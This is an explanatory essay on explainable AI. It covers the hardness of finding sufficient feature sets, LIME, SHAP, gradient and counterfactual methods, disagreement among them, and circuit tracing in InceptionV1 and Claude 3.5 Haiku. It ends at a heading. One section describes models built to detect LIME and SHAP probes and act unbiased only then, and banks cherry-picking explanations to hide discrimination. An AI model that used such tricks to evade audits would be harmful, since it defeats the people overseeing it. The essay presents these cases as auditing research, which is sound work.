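Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the input. A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. It is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a completed sudoku, even if finding one is slow. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no fast method for finding them. The class PP covers questions about majorities, such as whether a logical formula is true for more than half of its possible inputs. The obvious way to answer such a question is to count the inputs that make the formula true, but the number of possible inputs doubles with every extra feature.

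Deciding whether an input has a δ-relevant set of at most *k* features involves both finding the right set among a huge number of candidates and counting how often the classifier's answer stays the same. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that this problem is complete for the class NP^PP whenever δ is at least 1/2 and less than 1. NP^PP contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could answer any PP question in a single step, and "complete" means that this problem is as hard as any other in the class. For δ = 1, checking a set is easier in one respect, since a single counterexample is enough to reject it.

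Even finding a set somewhat bigger than the smallest, which would often be good enough, is hard in general. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where *d* is the number of features, for any α between 0 and 1. Keeping all the features gives a set at most *d* times as big as the smallest (unless the smallest is empty), so no fast algorithm can guarantee a result much better than keeping everything.

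The proof turns a hard logic problem into a classifier. The problem is to decide whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a given formula, which is the standard NP-complete problem. The classifier outputs 1 exactly when its first group of features encodes a solution or every feature in a second, much longer group is switched on. The input to explain has every feature switched on, so the output is 1.

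If the puzzle has a solution, fixing a few features in the first group is enough. The encoding uses several copies of each variable and counts the variable as true only if all its copies are on. A variable whose copies are set at random is therefore nearly always false, so fixing the copies of the variables that are true in the solution nearly always produces that solution. If the puzzle has no solution, the output can be 1 only when the whole second group is on, so an explanation has to fix almost all of that group. An algorithm that could find a roughly smallest set would therefore reveal whether the puzzle has a solution.

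The proof uses circuits made of simple logical operations, but neural networks of moderate size can imitate such circuits, so the result applies to networks too.

Later work shows that other kinds of explanation are also hard to compute. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, cites *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), by Bassan, Amir and Katz, and a 2025 paper by Adolfi and colleagues on finding small circuits inside networks. According to Oh, they prove that explaining single decisions, explaining whole models and finding such circuits are typically NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) or worse. Oh adds that this rules out strong guarantees of faithfulness except in highly restricted cases.

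It may still be possible to find a good explanation for a particular decision by a particular model, and to prove it correct. These theorems only rule out a method that is fast for *every* classifier in a large family, including classifiers built to encode logic puzzles.

### Where the problem is easier

Sufficient sets are much easier to check for some classifiers. If every feature can only help an applicant, as in the three-out-of-five rule, the bank can set the omitted features to "missing" and run the classifier once. If it still approves her, the set is sufficient, since no other values for those features could be worse for her. For a decision tree, a program can check that the fixed features block every path to an endpoint with a different answer. The work grows with the size of the tree rather than the number of possible inputs.

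Finding a *minimal* set is therefore fast for decision trees, but some other questions are hard. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) describes a language in which users can specify the kind of explanation they want, and proves that some questions in the language are NP-complete even for decision trees. However, a computer can find a minimum sufficient set for a tree with a manageable number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas. SAT solvers can take impractically long on some formulas, but researchers have used them successfully to explain several kinds of model.

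Counting is also less of a problem in practice than in theory. It is hard mainly because the true probability might be extremely close to δ, and people rarely care whether it is 0.8999 or 0.9001. Lucie's bank could run SmartCredit on 10,000 random completions of her file and usually learn the probability to within about one percentage point. Wäldchen and colleagues study a version of the problem that allows such errors. A randomised algorithm can then check a set easily, but finding one close to the smallest size is still NP-hard.

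The bank doesn't need the smallest set, however. If six features suffice and it finds a set of eight, Lucie has lost little. Macdonald and colleagues accept this and offer a method without guarantees. They give each feature a score from 0 to 1 for how firmly to hold it in place, and use gradient descent to minimise

(expected change in the output) + λ × (sum of the scores).

λ sets the penalty for length, as in CORELS. The scores rank the features, but nobody can rule out a much shorter explanation.

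### What solvers can do with neural networks

To prove that a set is sufficient for a neural network, a program has to cover infinitely many inputs at once. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, illustrate one way to do this with a network with three inputs and two classes. They fix the second and third inputs at 1 and let the first vary between 0 and 1. The program then works out the lowest and highest value each neuron could have, layer by layer. The score for class 1 lies between 15 and 22, and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. Class 2 always scores higher, so the two fixed inputs are a sufficient set.

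These ranges are often wider than necessary because the calculation ignores how neurons rise and fall together. If the final ranges overlap, the set may still be sufficient, but the program needs a slower, more precise method to check.

Bassan and colleagues speed this up by merging neurons that behave alike and tracking the largest error the merging could cause. Any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is then provably sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the program looks for a counterexample and tries it on the original network. If it works there, the feature being tested has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

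Their network for recognising handwritten digits has seven layers of 200 neurons and about 400,000 connections. Explaining one image took about two minutes on average with merging and three and a half without. Explanations took about 20 minutes per image for a network that recognises everyday objects and has more than four million connections, and nearly three hours for one that recognises traffic signs.

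SmartCredit has about 13 million connections, counting those from its input list. The length of that list is a bigger obstacle, because the program checks features one at a time. Lucie's file has about 100,000 features, compared with 784 pixels in the digit images and 1,024 in the other images.

Programs can save time by dropping many features at once, but features that are safe to drop individually may not be safe to drop together. If a bank approves anyone with a job or savings, an applicant who has both can lose either one and still be approved, but not both. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, calculate a limit on the combined effect of a group of pixels, so the program can safely drop the group at once. This also avoids having to choose an order for testing the pixels. They point out that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the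 explanation is supposed to reveal.

Even so, the exact solvers always ran out of time or memory on a small network with five convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. The paper's approximate method did finish, but one version took about 32 minutes per image. Its two most effective versions removed an average of 476 and 241 of the 1,024 pixels, so the explanation still contained more than half of the picture. Large language models are far too large for these methods.

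### Guarantees for small changes only

The proofs for neural networks also guarantee much less than the original definition of a sufficient set, because they let the omitted pixels vary only slightly from their values in the original picture, rather than take any value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, Bassan and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.01 for digits and traffic signs, but only 0.001 for everyday objects, because that network was sensitive to small changes. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so the guarantee for everyday objects covers no other picture that such a file could contain.

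Explanations get much longer when the pixels outside them may change more. For digits, explanations averaged 59 pixels with a permitted change of 0.007 and 219 pixels with a permitted change of 0.012. A short explanation is therefore unlikely if the other pixels may vary freely.

It also affects what we can conclude from an explanation. Bassan and colleagues show a traffic sign for which the edges of the arrow were sufficient, and they describe the pixels inside it as irrelevant. On another sign, they suggest that the red circle doesn't seem very important. They have proved only that the answer stays the same when those pixels change slightly and the others stay fixed. A larger change, such as painting the circle green, might change the answer.

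Still, proofs can reveal mistakes that sampling misses. Bassan and colleagues compared their method with Anchors and SIS, two popular programs that look for sufficient sets by trying random changes. Anchors was much faster, taking about a second or less per image, but its sets were sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the everyday objects. SIS did worse. The comparison is a little unfair to Anchors, which aims for a high probability rather than a guarantee, but it does show that sampling can't provide a guarantee.

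### Which random inputs to use

A probability of 90% is meaningful only once we say how to choose the random inputs. Wäldchen and colleagues, and Izza and colleagues, make every combination of features equally likely, which isn't true of real applicants. Suppose that 90% of the people who apply to the bank with the three-out-of-five rule have each feature, independently of the others. Fixing two features then gives a 99.9% probability of approval, instead of 87.5%. With none fixed, the probability is still 99.1%, so a bank that asks for δ = 0.99 could send an empty explanation. If only 10% of people have each feature, fixing two gives a probability of 27%.

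When Izza and colleagues ran Anchors on the spam data, its explanations averaged 6.3 features using the original data and 28 when every combination was equally likely. On a dataset of chess positions, the same change reduced the average from 7.9 features to 3.6.

Using realistic inputs can make an explanation unfaithful. In the example of the two protein clusters in cancer cells, suppose again that the model uses only A. If we fix B and take the other features from real patients who have B, nearly all of them also have A, so the set {B} passes the test. If we instead set the unfixed cluster by tossing a coin, {B} fails and {A} passes.

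Macdonald and colleagues partly avoid this problem. They let the user choose the distribution, but they fill in the omitted features independently of the fixed ones, which breaks the link between A and B. But this also creates inputs that would never occur, such as a horse's head surrounded by pieces of unrelated pictures or, for Lucie's file, a 20-year-old with 30 years of mortgage payments. A network may respond strangely to such inputs because its training data contained nothing like them, and the explanation will then partly reflect those responses.

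Rules about which combinations are possible have a similar effect on full guarantees. Suppose everybody with a guarantor also has a steady job and savings. Then "You have a guarantor" is a sufficient explanation by itself, because it implies the other two. Ruling out impossible applicants can shorten the shortest sufficient set but never lengthen it, since there are fewer cases to cover. But the guarantee then depends on the rule remaining true. If the bank later accepts guarantors for students with no job or savings, the old explanation is no longer sufficient, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

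## How common explanation methods filter, and what tests of them found

Most explanation software doesn't provide the guarantees that sufficient sets do. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who explain models as part of their jobs. All 25 used methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients, and 22 almost always ran more than one on the same prediction. Each method is a filter. The classifier of coloured blocks, which outputs 1 only for a blue box or a red cylinder, is small enough to show what each method discards.

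### Imitations, shares and changes

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, builds a simple model that imitates the original near one input. The program makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from an email, and runs the original model on each. It then looks for a simple model *g*, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that minimises

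Σ πₓ(y) × (f(y) − g(y))² + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the original model, and the sum runs over the altered copies *y*. The weight πₓ(y) is larger for copies closer to the original input *x*, and Ω(g) penalises complexity in *g*. The user sees the features with the largest coefficients in *g*. LIME's inventors used the method to show that an image classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them.

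For the blue box, LIME's explanation depends on how fast the weights fall. Suppose each altered feature multiplies a copy's weight by *w*. Colour and shape then each get a coefficient of (1 − w)/(1 + w) in the best-fitting sum. If *w* is 0.1, both coefficients are 0.82, and both features seem to matter a lot. If *w* is 1, both coefficients are 0, and neither feature seems to matter. LIME discards what the model does far from the input. It also discards how features combine, because a weighted sum can't express "blue *and* a box".

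SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. For a set of features *S*, let v(S) be the average output when the features in *S* keep their values and the others take values from some reference data. Feature *i* then receives

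φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where *n* is the number of features and the sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*. In words, φᵢ is the average change in the output when feature *i* joins, over all the orders in which the features could join one at a time.

One example is the lender who approves everyone except people with a debt and no savings. The probability of approval is 3/4 for an unknown applicant, 1/2 for one with a debt and 1 for one with savings. For an applicant with both, the debt changes the probability by −1/4 if it is considered first and by 0 if it is considered second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, −1/8. The savings add 1/4 if considered first and 1/2 if considered second, so their value is 3/8. The two values add up to 1/4, the difference between this applicant's result (1) and the average result (3/4).

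Colour and shape get 1/4 each for both the blue box and the red cylinder, so the values don't show that being a box helps a blue block and hurts a red one. Shapley values include the effects of combinations but average them into one number per feature. They are also slow to compute, since *n* features have 2ⁿ subsets. A version called KernelSHAP therefore estimates them from a sample of subsets, although a fast exact method exists for decision trees.

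For neural networks, developers often use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input rose slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the input's value. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input.

A counterfactual explanation instead describes a small change to the input that would change the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in 2017 as a way to meet the GDPR's demands. The program looks for the input *x′* closest to *x* for which f(x′) differs from f(x). The blue box has two equally close counterfactuals, because painting it red and swapping it for a cylinder would each change the output from 1 to 0. A counterfactual explanation describes one way of changing the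 decision and leaves out all the others.

These methods are old by the standards of AI, but people still use them. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe counterfactuals as widely used and run their tests with DiCE, a program from 2020. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that researchers are inventing new methods more slowly and that the open question is how to choose among them. For language models, much of the newer work is on the network's internals instead.

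### A useful input that predicts nothing

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, argue that popular methods can mislead people even about a tiny model that makes no mistakes. Suppose a model has to work out *z*, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. One sensor measures *z* plus some noise, and a second sensor measures only the noise:

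x₁ = z + n
x₂ = n

The best model is x₁ − x₂, which always equals *z*. If *z* is 1 and *n* is 3, then x₁ is 4, x₂ is 3 and the output is 1. Gradient × Input credits x₁ with 4 and x₂ with −3. SHAP gives the same numbers if the noise averages zero and the program fills in each missing input independently of the other. So x₂ looks nearly as important as x₁, although it is independent of *z* and can't predict *z* on its own.

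Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to determine whether a reading is high for that age. They cite proofs that gradient methods, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to suppressors.

This is correct as a report about the model. If x₂ rises from 3 to 4 and x₁ stays the same, the output falls from 1 to 0. The model would also be much less accurate without x₂. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, the best guess from x₁ alone is right only 63% of the time.

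The mistake comes from reading the list as a report about the world. A doctor who knows that age has no effect on the disease might see "age" near the top and reject a good model. A researcher might announce that age and the disease are connected.

Haufe and colleagues would dispute that the report is simply correct about the model. They point out that x₂ can't change on its own, because the same noise affects both sensors. If the noise rises from 3 to 5, the inputs become 6 and 5 and the output is still 1, so in that sense the model's output doesn't depend on the noise. They also doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning.

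The disagreement seems to be about which changes matter. Someone with access to the file can change only x₂ and see a real effect on the program's output. But a patient can't grow older while everything that depends on age stays the same, so advice based on changing one entry may be useless to her.

No filter on the complete trace could solve this problem, because the trace doesn't include the fact that the two sensors share their noise, which is a fact about the data. "Subtract x₂ from x₁" is the whole model, and a reader who doesn't know about the shared noise could still wrongly conclude that x₂ predicts *z*. Haufe and colleagues therefore apply the same criticism to inherently interpretable models.

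### Methods that disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen two explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Most interviewees didn't mind if the numbers differed, but they expected the methods to agree on which features mattered most, in what order and in which direction.

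Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures and applied them to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. The simplest measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. Krishna and colleagues tested the methods on records of 4,937 defendants with COMPAS scores, records of 1,000 German loan applicants, news articles and a large set of photographs.

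Agreement was poor for the news articles. Each explanation ranked the words in a sentence, and the researchers compared the top 11. For most pairs of methods, less than 10% of the top words matched in both word and position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well when ranking the same large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

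Feature agreement was higher on the COMPAS data, but those records have only seven features, and the researchers compared the top five. Any two lists of five must therefore share at least three features, and random lists would share 71% on average.

Two methods can give conflicting results without either being wrong. For the model x₁ − x₂, the gradient is always 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. If *z* is 1 and the noise is −3, the inputs are −2 and −3, and Gradient × Input gives −2 for x₁ and +3 for x₂. The signs are opposite for both features because the gradient measures how the output would change if an input rose slightly, while Gradient × Input divides up the difference between the output and its value when all inputs are zero.

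This probably explains a pattern in the COMPAS results. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad both disagreed strongly with Gradient × Input. In a model that just adds up weighted inputs, SmoothGrad equals the plain gradient, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals Gradient × Input.

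Users would need to know all this to choose sensibly, but few seem to. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for a network trained on the COMPAS data to a second group, made up of researchers and industry data scientists. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. In 86% of responses about how they resolve such conflicts, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

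*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Users would have fewer conflicts to resolve, but agreement isn't evidence that an explanation is right for their purpose. For example, all the methods above would assign importance to x₂. Tests of faithfulness can't settle whether an explanation is right either, because they also disagree with each other.

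### Looking for a fault nobody suspects

Explanations have exposed faults such as the watermark on the horse pictures, but we can't tell from those successes how often explanations miss one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted faults so they knew what the explanations should reveal. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every hand X-ray of a child before puberty, then trained a network to sort X-rays by age group. In other tests they added stripes or blurred the background, and they also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

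A network counted as faulty if adding the planted signal to pictures from other classes changed its answer to the tagged class more than 85% of the time. A normal network had to change its answer this way less than 10% of the time.

Heatmaps from the faulty networks highlighted the tag. For the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal heatmap marking only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, where 1 means identical. But heatmaps from normal networks, which didn't rely on the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the same pictures. So a developer who sees a bright tag can't safely conclude that the network depends on it. The methods were also poor at revealing the blurred backgrounds.

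The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty network was 4. With any of three kinds of explanation, it was 3, so people were more cautious but didn't reject the network. One kind, which listed the most influential training pictures, also produced a median of 3 for a normal network, so it didn't help people tell the two apart.

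When the researchers warned people about possible planted signals, the median fell to 2 for TCAV and stayed at 3 for the other methods. TCAV measures how much a network relies on a concept the user names in advance, so it works best for someone who already suspects the fault.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply that explanations contain more information than people notice. For each of three planted signals, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks. They trained another classifier to tell from a single explanation whether it came from a faulty network, and tested it on explanations of networks that weren't used to train it. The classifier was right 57% to 100% of the time, depending on the signal, the pictures and the kind of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. For heatmaps of coloured 3D shapes it was almost always right,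 even for pictures without the planted signal, where the researchers could see nothing suspicious.

Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In one test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for revealing a known fault, and ideal heatmaps scored 1.000. This makes the scores for the X-rays hard to interpret, but it doesn't affect the study of 200 people.

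Their own result is of limited use to a developer looking for an unknown fault, who wouldn't have the kind of training data it relied on. The classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already labelled as faulty or normal, and the faulty ones all had the same planted signal as the networks in the test. Still, the result shows that people miss some faults because they can't read evidence that the explanation does contain.

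### Explainers with something to hide

The developers in these tests want to find the fault. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish such cooperative situations from adversarial ones, where the giver and the recipient of an explanation want different things. A bank that has refused Lucie a loan, for example, would like an explanation that she can't contest.

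The bank would have many explanations to choose from. For each applicant in the German credit data, researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations of the same model's decision. The bank could also get different explanations by training another kind of model. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one kind of model worked for another that had made the same decision. With SHAP, the bank can change the result by choosing the reference data. In one artificial example, comparing a person with her own group instead of the whole population moved nearly all the attribution from one feature to the other.

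Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no "true reason" for a decision. The examples support the slightly weaker conclusion that there are many true statements about why the model decided as it did and no neutral way to choose among them, as when several sufficient sets are equally short.

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, illustrate this with one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. According to one program, he needed only a bank account to be approved, and according to another, he needed other investments. A third changed all 14 entries in his file. A bank could bring any feature into the explanation by switching programs. It could also adjust a program's settings or, if the program uses random numbers, rerun it until it produces a convenient explanation. Goethals and colleagues suggest that a company might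 do this to avoid liability or increase its profits, and they stress that every explanation would be technically correct.

A company can also design a model to produce misleading explanations. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can discriminate against real people while its LIME and SHAP explanations make it look harmless. Both methods test the model on altered inputs, many of which don't resemble any real person, so the model can discriminate when an input looks real and give unbiased outputs otherwise.

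### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, prove that a single explanation can't show a customer that a company is honest. They compare the company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and tells them it was their shoes. The proof assumes that the customer sees only the decision and the explanation, and it describes how a dishonest bank could always get away with it:

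1. The bank refuses an applicant with a classifier that uses forbidden features.
2. It finds a second classifier that ignores those features and also refuses this applicant.
3. It explains the second classifier's decision.

An honest bank that used the second classifier would give the same decision and the same explanation, so the applicant can't tell the two banks apart. Such a classifier always exists, because each permitted classifier that refuses her has a counterpart that gives everybody the opposite answer and so accepts her. Exactly half of the permitted classifiers could therefore serve as the second one.

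An explanation of a decision tree's output can mislead simply by leaving out one of the tree's questions. Suppose a club turns away people in disguise only if they are 60 or older. It can tell a disguised man of 62 that he can't come in because of his disguise. A set of facts sufficient for the decision would also have to include his age, but he can't tell that the disguise alone wasn't sufficient unless he finds out that the club let in a disguised man of 49.

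Two applicants with the same permitted features but different results would expose the bank's use of other features. Le Merrer and Trédan tested how hard such pairs are to find, using neural networks trained on the German credit data. They replaced real applicants' employment, age, sex, marital status and status as a foreigner with those of another applicant. This changed the decision in 4.25% of cases. Replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

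At those rates, an examiner would need about 106 random swaps for a 99% chance of finding a revealing pair when all four features change, and about 1,700 when only sex and marital status change. An examiner with access to the model could easily run that many tests. Lucie can't, and a bank could block anyone who sent it hundreds of invented applications. The proof is therefore a good reason to give regulators access to models, but it doesn't show that a dishonest bank can't be caught.

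### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

The bouncer's explanation describes a classifier that he doesn't use. Hinns and colleagues study a subtler manipulation, in which the explanation is true of the real model. In their example, Bob refuses Alice a loan and tells her that she would have got it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She would also have got it if she had identified as male. Bob claims to prefer explanations that change as few features as possible, so he should have given her the one about gender.

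One paper defines a counterfactual as cherry-picked if it isn't the best one available according to the provider's own ranking. It then examines whether an auditor could detect this when the model is trained on census data and the provider never reports a change to sex, relationship or marital status.

In the easiest case, the auditor has the model, the code and the random seeds, which fix the program's random choices, and can run everything again. When the provider claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, the auditor found that some of the reported ones weren't the closest. When the provider claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found no violations in the first 10 cases, because there was always an equally short explanation that avoided the sensitive features. When the auditor checked 100 cases, 8 of them broke the claimed rule.

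Without the seeds, the auditor has to judge by the quality of the explanations, and this failed. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each with one run that avoided the sensitive features and one that didn't. In 25 pairs, the run that avoided them needed *fewer* changes on average. DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so chance can affect the number of changes more than dishonesty does. A provider can also look at all the explanations before announcing a ranking that favours the one it likes.

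An auditor concerned about discrimination can test for it more easily without the bank's explanations. Anyone who can run the model can change the sex in every file and count how many decisions change. Bordt and colleagues recommend this approach and argue that the explanations become useless once an examiner can query the model. That is a little overstated, because a search for counterfactuals may find a combination that nobody had thought to test, though the examiner should be the one to run it.

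### Defences and proposed standards

Critics of post hoc explanations still accept them in some settings. Bordt and colleagues consider them useful for debugging and scientific research, where everyone involved has the same goal and can check the results. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other tests.

Goethals and colleagues mention that loan applicants may also benefit from seeing several explanations. The Australian applicant could compare opening a bank account with making an investment and choose the one he could manage. The bank's freedom to choose an explanation causes trouble mainly when it shows him only one.

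Some proposed standards for explanations conflict. In their 2017 case for Integrated Gradients, Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proposed that a feature must get some credit if changing it alone from its baseline value changes the output. For the model x₁ − x₂, this rule requires giving credit to x₂. Haufe and colleagues regard such rules as sanity checks that don't establish whether an explanation is correct. They would instead require, at minimum, that an important feature have a statistical association with the variable the model is meant to predict, which rules out giving credit to x₂.

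Their requirement is hard to apply to the coloured blocks. If all four kinds of block are equally common, half of the blue blocks and half of the red ones get a 1, so colour alone has no association with the answer, and neither does shape. If the requirement were applied to one feature at a time, it would exclude both features and leave the explanation empty. If it were applied to combinations of features, it would allow x₂ again, because x₁ and x₂ together determine *z*. It would need a further condition to separate the two cases.

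Their proposal is better on the order of work. They want researchers to begin with what a particular user needs to know, state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method, prove what it does and test it on data where the right answer is known. "Which measurements are connected with this disease?" and "Which entries in this file would change the result?" would then be separate problems, and x₂ would belong in the answer to the second but not the first. Tests with known answers are also limited, because researchers have to plant the faults, and real faults may be harder to see than a hospital tag.

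When an explainer can't be trusted, Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the procedure in advance. The bank would disclose its ranking rule, its random seeds and the amount of computing it uses, and regulators would set common standards for each industry. A standard that required the bank to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes would still let it hide the role of sex whenever a change in income alone would also have reversed the decision. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the bank to report the forbidden feature whenever counterfactuals tie for the fewest changes.

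## Filtering the computation inside the network

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations describe a decision in terms of its input. Lucie could learn something from them about her income or her French films, but nothing about the neuron with the output of 13,483. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of research that filters the complete trace by keeping parts of the network itself and describing how they affect one another. Chris Olah, one of its best-known researchers, compares it to reverse engineering a program that exists only in the form a machine can run. In his comparison, the weights are the program, and the neurons' outputs, called activations, are the values it holds in memory.

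The classifier of coloured blocks is easy to build as a small network. Let *c* be 1 for blue and 0 for red, and let *s* be 1 for a box and 0 for a cylinder. Two neurons are enough:

h₁ = max(0, c + s − 1)
h₂ = max(0, 1 − c − s)
output = h₁ + h₂

The first neuron is 1 only for a blue box, and the second is 1 only for a red cylinder. So the network outputs 1 for a blue box because the first neuron is active. The Shapley values, 1/4 each for colour and shape, couldn't express this combination. The neuron explanation is specific to this network, since another network could give the same four answers with different neurons.

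In a network with thousands or millions of neurons, researchers usually go through five steps, and they can lose information at each one:

1. They choose units, such as single neurons or groups of neurons. If the network stores something across units they didn't choose, they may miss it.
2. They label each unit, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most. A short label leaves out weaker and rarer responses.
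3. They trace how the units affect one another. To make this manageable, they often hold part of the network fixed, which leaves out how that part reached its state.
4. They prune the weak connections, although many weak connections can add up to a large effect.
5. They intervene, by changing a unit in the original network and checking whether the output changes as expected. This tests the parts they kept more than the parts they discarded.

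### Curve detectors in an image classifier

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes how Olah's team analysed InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, using single neurons as units. Each neuron in the network's early layers responds to a small patch of the picture. To label a neuron, the team had a program generate the image that activated it most. They grouped neurons with similar images into families such as lines, colour contrasts and curves.

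They then followed the connections backwards from the curve neurons to the input. The first neurons detect simple edges, later ones combine the edges into lines and slight bends, and the curve neurons combine those into curves. A group of connected units that performs a particular function is called a circuit. The curve circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 weights, a third as many as SmartCredit has between its layers, and the team could describe it in a few sentences.

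The researchers tested whether the curve neurons responded to curves in general or only to particular curved objects. They tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fillings, and the neurons responded to all of them. One member of the team then built a curve detector by hand, choosing every weight from the description alone. It responded to test pictures much as the original did.

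This last test is unusually good evidence that the filter worked, because a detector built from the description should have failed if the description had left out something essential. But the circuit is only an early stage of the network, so it doesn't explain why InceptionV1 classifies a particular photograph as a dog. The circuit also detects curves, a concept people already had.

### Tracing one answer through a language model

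A language model is also a classifier. Its input is a text, and its classes are the tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) on a fixed list. It gives every token a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks a token that is likely to come next. To write a paragraph, it adds that token to the text, classifies the longer text, and repeats. Explaining why the model picked a token therefore means explaining one classification.

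Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, explain single tokens chosen by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method. The researchers didn't use neurons as units, because they thought that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what Haiku's neurons contribute at each layer. It has 30 million units, which they call features, but only about 235 of them are active at each token on average. Training minimised

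(error in reproducing the neurons' contributions) + λ × (penalty for active features).

The copy isn't perfect. For Haiku, its normalised error was 21.7%, where 0% would be an exact match. When the researchers replaced a smaller research model's neurons with a copy, the most likely next token stayed the same in about half of cases. They had excluded tokens that the model predicted easily, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary text.

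When they study a particular prompt, they add "error nodes" that correct the transcoder's errors. The numbers then match the original model's exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes. The researchers also freeze attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, at the values it had for that prompt.

The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs, and its edges show how much each node adds to or subtracts from another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program has to prune them. It ignores whether each edge is positive or negative and scales the edges so that the inputs to every node add up to 1. If *A* is the table of these shares and *I* is the identity matrix, the influence of each node on every other, over routes of all lengths, is

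A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Suppose a "Texas" feature supplies 60% of the input to the output "Austin", and a "Dallas" feature supplies 50% of the input to "Texas" and directly supplies 10% of the input to "Austin". The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.4.

By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges. Some pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group similar nodes by hand and draw a diagram with a few boxes.

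No single figure measures how much of the computation this filtering leaves unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues use a completeness score, which is 1 if none of the input to the important nodes comes from error nodes or pruned nodes. In one graph, for a prompt about an acronym, the default pruning left 55 nodes and gave a score of 0.70. Milder pruning raised the score to 0.87 but left 236 nodes. The score doesn't count the frozen attention as missing, and the researchers chose not to calculate it for the hand-drawn diagrams, which leave out dull but necessary parts of the graph.

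### From Dallas to Austin

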